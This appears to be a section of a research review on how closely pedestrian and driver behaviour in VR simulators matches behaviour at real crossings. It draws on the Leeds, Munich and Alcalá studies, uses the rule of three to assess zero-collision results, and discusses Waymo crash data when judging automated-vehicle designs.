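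## How well does behaviour in virtual reality match behaviour on the street?

Behavioural validity is how closely people's behaviour in a simulator matches their behaviour on the street. Recruiting more participants does not make up for a poor match. In their 2025 comparison of the linked Leeds simulators with real crossings, Kalantari and colleagues distinguish two forms of validity. A simulator has absolute validity if its measurements equal those from real traffic, and relative validity if it reproduces the patterns, even when the values differ.

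Suppose that pedestrians go first in 80% of encounters at a real zebra crossing and 50% at a real unmarked one, and that the figures in virtual reality are 65% and 35%. The simulator then has relative validity but not absolute validity. A researcher could use it to learn that pedestrians go first more often at a zebra crossing, but not to predict how often they will do so.

### Leeds on the street and in the simulator

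Kalantari and colleagues recorded two zebra crossings in Leeds for a week each in May 2022, using lamp-post sensors that tracked each road user's position and speed. One was an ordinary zebra, and the other was staggered, with a refuge in the middle of the road, like the simulated crossing. Software picked out 813 possible encounters, and the team kept 562 after watching the videos.

As in the simulator, pedestrians went first more often when the time gap was longer, and drivers then lost less time. The share of pedestrians going first at each gap correlated strongly with the share in the simulator (0.94 for the staggered crossing and 0.90 for the ordinary one).

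These correlations are less impressive than they look, because each rests on only five points, one per time gap, and any two curves that rise with the gap will correlate strongly, even if one is much lower or flatter. At 5 seconds, significantly fewer pedestrians went first on the street than in the simulator, which Kalantari and colleagues attribute to sensor errors or unmeasured influences. They also report an effect size below 0.35 at every gap. Every pedestrian in the simulator went first at 5 seconds, so an effect that small would mean that at least 97% did so on the street. A difference of at most 3 percentage points could hardly be that significant in samples of this size, so either the significance result or the effect size is probably wrong.

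Measurement of the time gap also starts earlier on the street, about 3 seconds before the pedestrian reaches the kerb, compared with about 1 second in the simulator. With a 4-second gap, a car that keeps its speed is therefore 1 second away when the pedestrian reaches the kerb on the street, and 3 seconds away in the simulator. Pedestrians on the street who went first at short gaps must often have relied on a driver who slowed while they were still walking up to the kerb. The bus stop in the simulator hid that part of the encounter.

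The absolute values differed too. Drivers who let the pedestrian go first lost an average of 4.49 seconds in the simulator and 2.56 on the street. Kalantari and colleagues suggest that the instruction to hurry made both sides more competitive, or that people brake differently in a simulated car. Speed may explain more of the difference. On the street, each extra 1 m/s of initial speed was associated with about 0.2 seconds more delay. Most real cars were travelling below 12 m/s, while most simulated ones were doing 12 to 15. If the real cars were 6 m/s slower on average, that would account for about 1.3 seconds of the 1.9-second difference.

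The comparison leaves out unmarked crossings because the team found no suitable one in Leeds with enough one-to-one encounters. Unmarked crossings made up half of the simulator experiment, and priority was most open to negotiation there.

In a harder test, reported in his thesis, Kalantari used the model parameters fitted to the 32 simulator pairs, unchanged, to predict the 562 street encounters. None of the five models predicted them well, although the same models worked when he refitted them to the street data. He suspects the waiting-time parameter was the cause, because waiting time mattered in the simulator but real pedestrians rarely waited more than 5 seconds. Because the simulator parameters did not carry over to the street, tuning an AV on simulator data alone is risky.

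### The same task with real and virtual cars

Feldstein and Dyszak (2020), in *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*, had 30 people face an approaching car on a real road and in a virtual reality headset. Participants stepped back as soon as they felt it was no longer safe to cross.

In *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues (2021) tested three separate groups of 30 people. One group stood beside a closed lane in a car park near Munich while two cars drove past, 1 to 5 seconds apart, at 30 or 50 km/h. Participants stepped forward if and when they would have started to cross between the cars. The other two groups did the same in virtual copies of the car park, one in a CAVE and one in headsets.

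| | Real cars | CAVE | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time gap still judged safe (Feldstein and Dyszak) | 2.8 s | – | about 2 s |
| Share of gaps accepted (Schneider and colleagues) | 47.5% | 45.0% | 36.0% |
| Start of crossing, compared with the track, at a 3-second gap and 50 km/h (same study) | – | 0.5 s later | 0.4 s later |
| Accepted gaps that would have led to a collision (same study) | 3.8% | 11.5% | 2.8% |

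The first two rows seem to conflict, since people in headsets accepted shorter gaps in one study and fewer gaps in the other. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people take longer to decide in virtual reality, which would explain both results. Someone who has to step back when crossing becomes unsafe will do so late and appear to accept a short gap, while someone who has to step forward will miss gaps they would have taken outdoors.

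A delay of half a second is large compared with many of the effects researchers look for. In the CAVE, people accepted nearly as many gaps as on the track but started later, so about three times as many of their crossings would have ended in a collision. Nobody crossed, so Schneider and colleagues calculated this from each person's walking speed. Part of the delay may have come from this CAVE, which, unlike the one in Leeds, had no picture on the floor. A car directly in front of the participant therefore disappeared from view, and people may have waited until they were sure it had gone.

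Feldstein and Dyszak also found that people judged real cars by time but virtual ones by distance, apparently ignoring speed. For example, a pedestrian who regards any car more than 20 metres away as safe accepts a gap of 2.4 seconds at 30 km/h but only 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h. A headset experiment that compares slow and fast AVs could therefore exaggerate people's willingness to cross in front of the faster one at a given time gap.

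Schneider and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, because higher speed significantly increased acceptance in both simulators but not on the track. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the estimated effect on the track was about two-thirds as large as in the simulators, a difference well within the uncertainty of the estimates. They have better evidence for safety margins, where their statistical model did find that the effect of speed depended on the setting.

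### An automated car and its digital copy

Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioural Gap Assessment of Human-Vehicle Interaction in Real and Virtual Reality-Based Scenarios*, made a comparison closer to the usual automated-vehicle experiment. Eighteen people aged 24 to 62 crossed in front of an automated car at a real crosswalk at the University of Alcalá in Spain and at a virtual copy of it, seen through a headset. The car approached at 30 km/h and stopped for them, braking either gently (0.9 m/s²) or firmly (1.8 m/s²).

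In half of these crossings, a light on the front of the car turned from red to green once the car had covered 30% of its braking distance. That works out to 1.6 seconds after the car began braking gently, or 0.8 seconds after it began braking firmly, so people could already see some slowing.

Without the light, people felt safer on the real crosswalk than on the virtual one and set off while the car was farther away. With the light on, these differences were no longer significant. Martín Serrano and colleagues conclude that the discrepancy disappears, but 18 people are too few to establish that, and the average distance still seems to have been larger on the real crosswalk in both conditions with the light.

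The light's effect differed between the settings. When the car braked firmly, the light led people in virtual reality to set off while the car was farther away, but it had no detectable effect on that distance outdoors. Under gentle braking, however, the light increased the number of strides people took in the four seconds around their decision more on the real crosswalk (from 2.5 to 3.3) than on the virtual one (from 2.2 to 2.5). The experiment therefore gives no simple way to convert a signal's effect in a headset into its effect on a street.

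People looked at the virtual car for longer than the real one in every condition, mostly while they were already crossing. Martín Serrano and colleagues attribute this to curiosity. Studies that use gaze to measure trust or workload may therefore also be measuring the novelty of the display.

### Why people behave differently

The absence of danger is the most obvious possible reason for people to behave differently in virtual reality, and it should make them bolder. Kalantari and colleagues use it to explain why pedestrians walked more slowly in the simulator than on the street, since people who feel safe have less reason to hurry. However, *Decoding Pedestrian Stress on Urban Streets using Electrodermal Activity Monitoring* cites a 2017 comparison in which average walking speed in virtual reality matched published norms.

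In Schneider and colleagues' study, people in the simulators rated their decisions as less safe, and a collision as more likely, than people on the track did. They also expected to be more cautious in real life, while people on the track expected to take more risks. But people accepted more gaps with real cars than in any of the simulators.

Researchers often ask participants whether they behaved as they would on a street, but the Munich answers suggest that people are poor judges of how a simulator changes their behaviour. Tran and Parker relied on such self-reports for their scenes with several road users, since reproducing those scenes with real traffic would be complex and potentially dangerous.

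Headsets can also distort distance, typically making things look closer than they are. If a car 40 metres away looks 32 metres away, and its speed of 10 m/s looks like 8, it still seems 4 seconds away. A pedestrian who judges by time would still judge the gap correctly, but one who judges by distance would wait unnecessarily.

Newer headsets seem to have reduced this problem, but people can still misjudge speed. In *The Reality of Virtual Reality*, Bhagavathula, Williams and colleagues (2018) had people do the same tasks in matching real and virtual settings. According to Schneider and colleagues, participants thought the virtual vehicle was going faster than the real one. If a car 40 metres away seems to be doing 12 m/s instead of 10, it appears to be 3.3 seconds away instead of 4, so people would be too cautious.

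Schneider and colleagues report that people in that experiment were less willing to cross in virtual reality, while *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* reports no significant difference in the same crossing decisions. Both accounts can be right, because a drop may be large enough to matter but measured too imprecisely to be statistically significant.

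Schneider and colleagues cite an experiment in which vehicles approaching from the side seemed more dangerous in virtual reality, possibly because the headset's narrow view made them appear suddenly at the edge of the display.

Simulator sickness mainly distorts drivers' behaviour. A pedestrian who steps out late forces a sudden stop, and Kalantari notes in his thesis that the discomfort of such a stop in a simulator may change how drivers behave afterwards. A driver who brakes early to avoid feeling ill would look courteous in the data. Repeated encounters in the simulator add to the mismatch, because street recordings mostly capture strangers meeting once.

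Most participants are also young. Schneider and colleagues' participants were 20 to 35, much like the pedestrians in the Leeds simulator. On the Leeds streets, pedestrians walked about 0.1 m/s slower with each step up in age group (under 20, 20 to 60, over 60). This adds only about a quarter of a second to crossing a 4.5-metre lane, so walking speed is probably not the main problem. Age may also affect how people cope with the equipment. Schneider and colleagues cite a study in which 11- and 12-year-olds crossed more slowly and had more collisions in a headset than in a CAVE, so a simulator that works for students may not work for children.

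Samples also tend to come from one country, with its own rules and habits. A British pedestrian has learned what British drivers usually do at a zebra crossing, and keeps those expectations in virtual reality. Schneider and colleagues' track was in Germany and both their simulators were in France, so national habits could have contributed to the differences they found, though they think this unlikely.

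Augmented reality may offer a compromise between virtual reality and street studies. In *Augmented reality for supporting the interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (Aleva, Tabone and colleagues, 2024), 28 people stood beside a closed road on the Delft campus, wearing a headset with cameras that showed them the real road with a virtual AV driving along it. This keeps the daylight and surroundings of a real street and lets the experimenter repeat the vehicle's approach exactly. But participants could not walk and instead held down a button for as long as crossing felt safe, and the virtual car cast no shadow. The sample was also still narrow, as 19 of the 28 were students and 26 were Dutch.

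### What zero collisions can show

Kalantari and colleagues recorded no collisions in the 1,279 encounters of the Leeds simulator experiment. It would be easy to take this as evidence of safety, but a simple calculation shows how little it proves. If every encounter carries the same collision risk p, the chance of getting through all 1,279 without one is (1 − p)¹²⁷⁹. The highest risk still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%:

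(1 − p)¹²⁷⁹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 1,279 ≈ 0.23%

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the answer is about 3 divided by the number of trials. The Leeds result is therefore compatible with one collision per 430 encounters.

Even that is generous, because the encounters came from only 32 pairs and so are not independent. In the extreme case, if each pair counts as a single observation, the limit would be 3 ÷ 32, or about 9%.

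The risk at real crossings is far lower than either figure. Aleva and colleagues put pedestrian deaths worldwide at 300,000 a year. If each of the world's 8 billion people crossed just one street a day, that would be about one death in 10 million crossings. The true risk per crossing is probably lower, since many people cross more often and some of these deaths happen elsewhere on the road. Even with 100 injuries for every death, the risk of being hurt would be about one in 100,000.

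By the rule of three, researchers would need 300,000 encounters without a collision to show that the collision risk is below one in 100,000 per encounter. At 40 encounters per pair, that is 7,500 pairs of participants. Participants would also have to be as careful as they are on a street, and the instructions can easily prevent that. When Kearney and colleagues asked people to cross as often as possible, 8% of the crossings ended in a collision.

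### What cars already in service add

AVs on public roads have produced crash data, which simulators cannot. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles without a driver (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). The company calculates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It puts the reduction at 82% (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*). Together, these figures imply roughly 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

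Waymo puts its reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Loupia reports that the company's advantage is also larger for pedestrians and cyclists, whom the virtual experiments mostly study.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The human rate is close to the 3.8 implied by Waymo's own figures, but the rate for Waymo's cars is nearly twice the 0.7 implied there. The two analyses may have counted different kinds of crash.

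Crash rates also differ between cities, which the average doesn't show. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical of the comparison itself, because crash data for automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Both articles give reason to doubt the exact percentage, but little reason to doubt that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers overall.

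However, a low crash rate does not mean that the cars negotiate well. Crash records would not include the robotaxis that Geoffrey Fowler recorded failing to stop in San Francisco unless the cars had hit somebody. The records also leave out pedestrians who stepped back onto the kerb, waited ten seconds because they could not tell what a stationary car would do, or started taking a different route. An AV that stood still while people walked in front of it would not appear either.

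Crash rates per mile also combine everything a car does, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether a roof light or earlier braking made a difference. Two AV designs that both avoid collisions could have identical crash records even if one leaves pedestrians unsure for five seconds longer, a difference that a virtual experiment can measure directly.

### Comparing designs

Defenders of virtual studies can reply that the studies compare designs, which does not require predicting crash rates. Kalantari and colleagues argue that the differences they found between simulator and street may come more from the study's design, such as the instruction to hurry, than from simulation itself. They recommend combining simulators with street observations, because each makes up for weaknesses in the other.

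Virtual reality can still compare designs accurately if it distorts them all equally. Suppose that pedestrians on a street set off after 3 seconds in front of an automated vehicle without a signal and after 2.5 seconds in front of one with a signal. If a headset delays everybody by 0.4 seconds, the times become 3.4 and 2.9 seconds, and the signal's benefit is still half a second. But if the headset adds 0.8 seconds without the signal and only 0.3 with it, the measured benefit doubles to one second. Martín Serrano and colleagues' results suggest that such uneven distortion does happen, since virtual reality seemed to make people more cautious mainly when the car had no signal.

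Kalantari and colleagues also hope to use linked simulators to study near misses and crashes, which are too rare to study on the street. Their validation helps least with these events because they compared ordinary encounters at zebra crossings. People who choose gaps realistically may still react unrealistically to a car that is about to hit them.

There is even less evidence for cyclists. Kaiser and colleagues checked only the path of their shuttle bus, not how cyclists decide whether to yield to it.

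Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by repeating part of an experiment outdoors. If they tested ten signals in a headset, they could try the best and worst on a closed road with a real car. If the difference between the two was about the same size in both places, the headset results for the other eight would be more credible.
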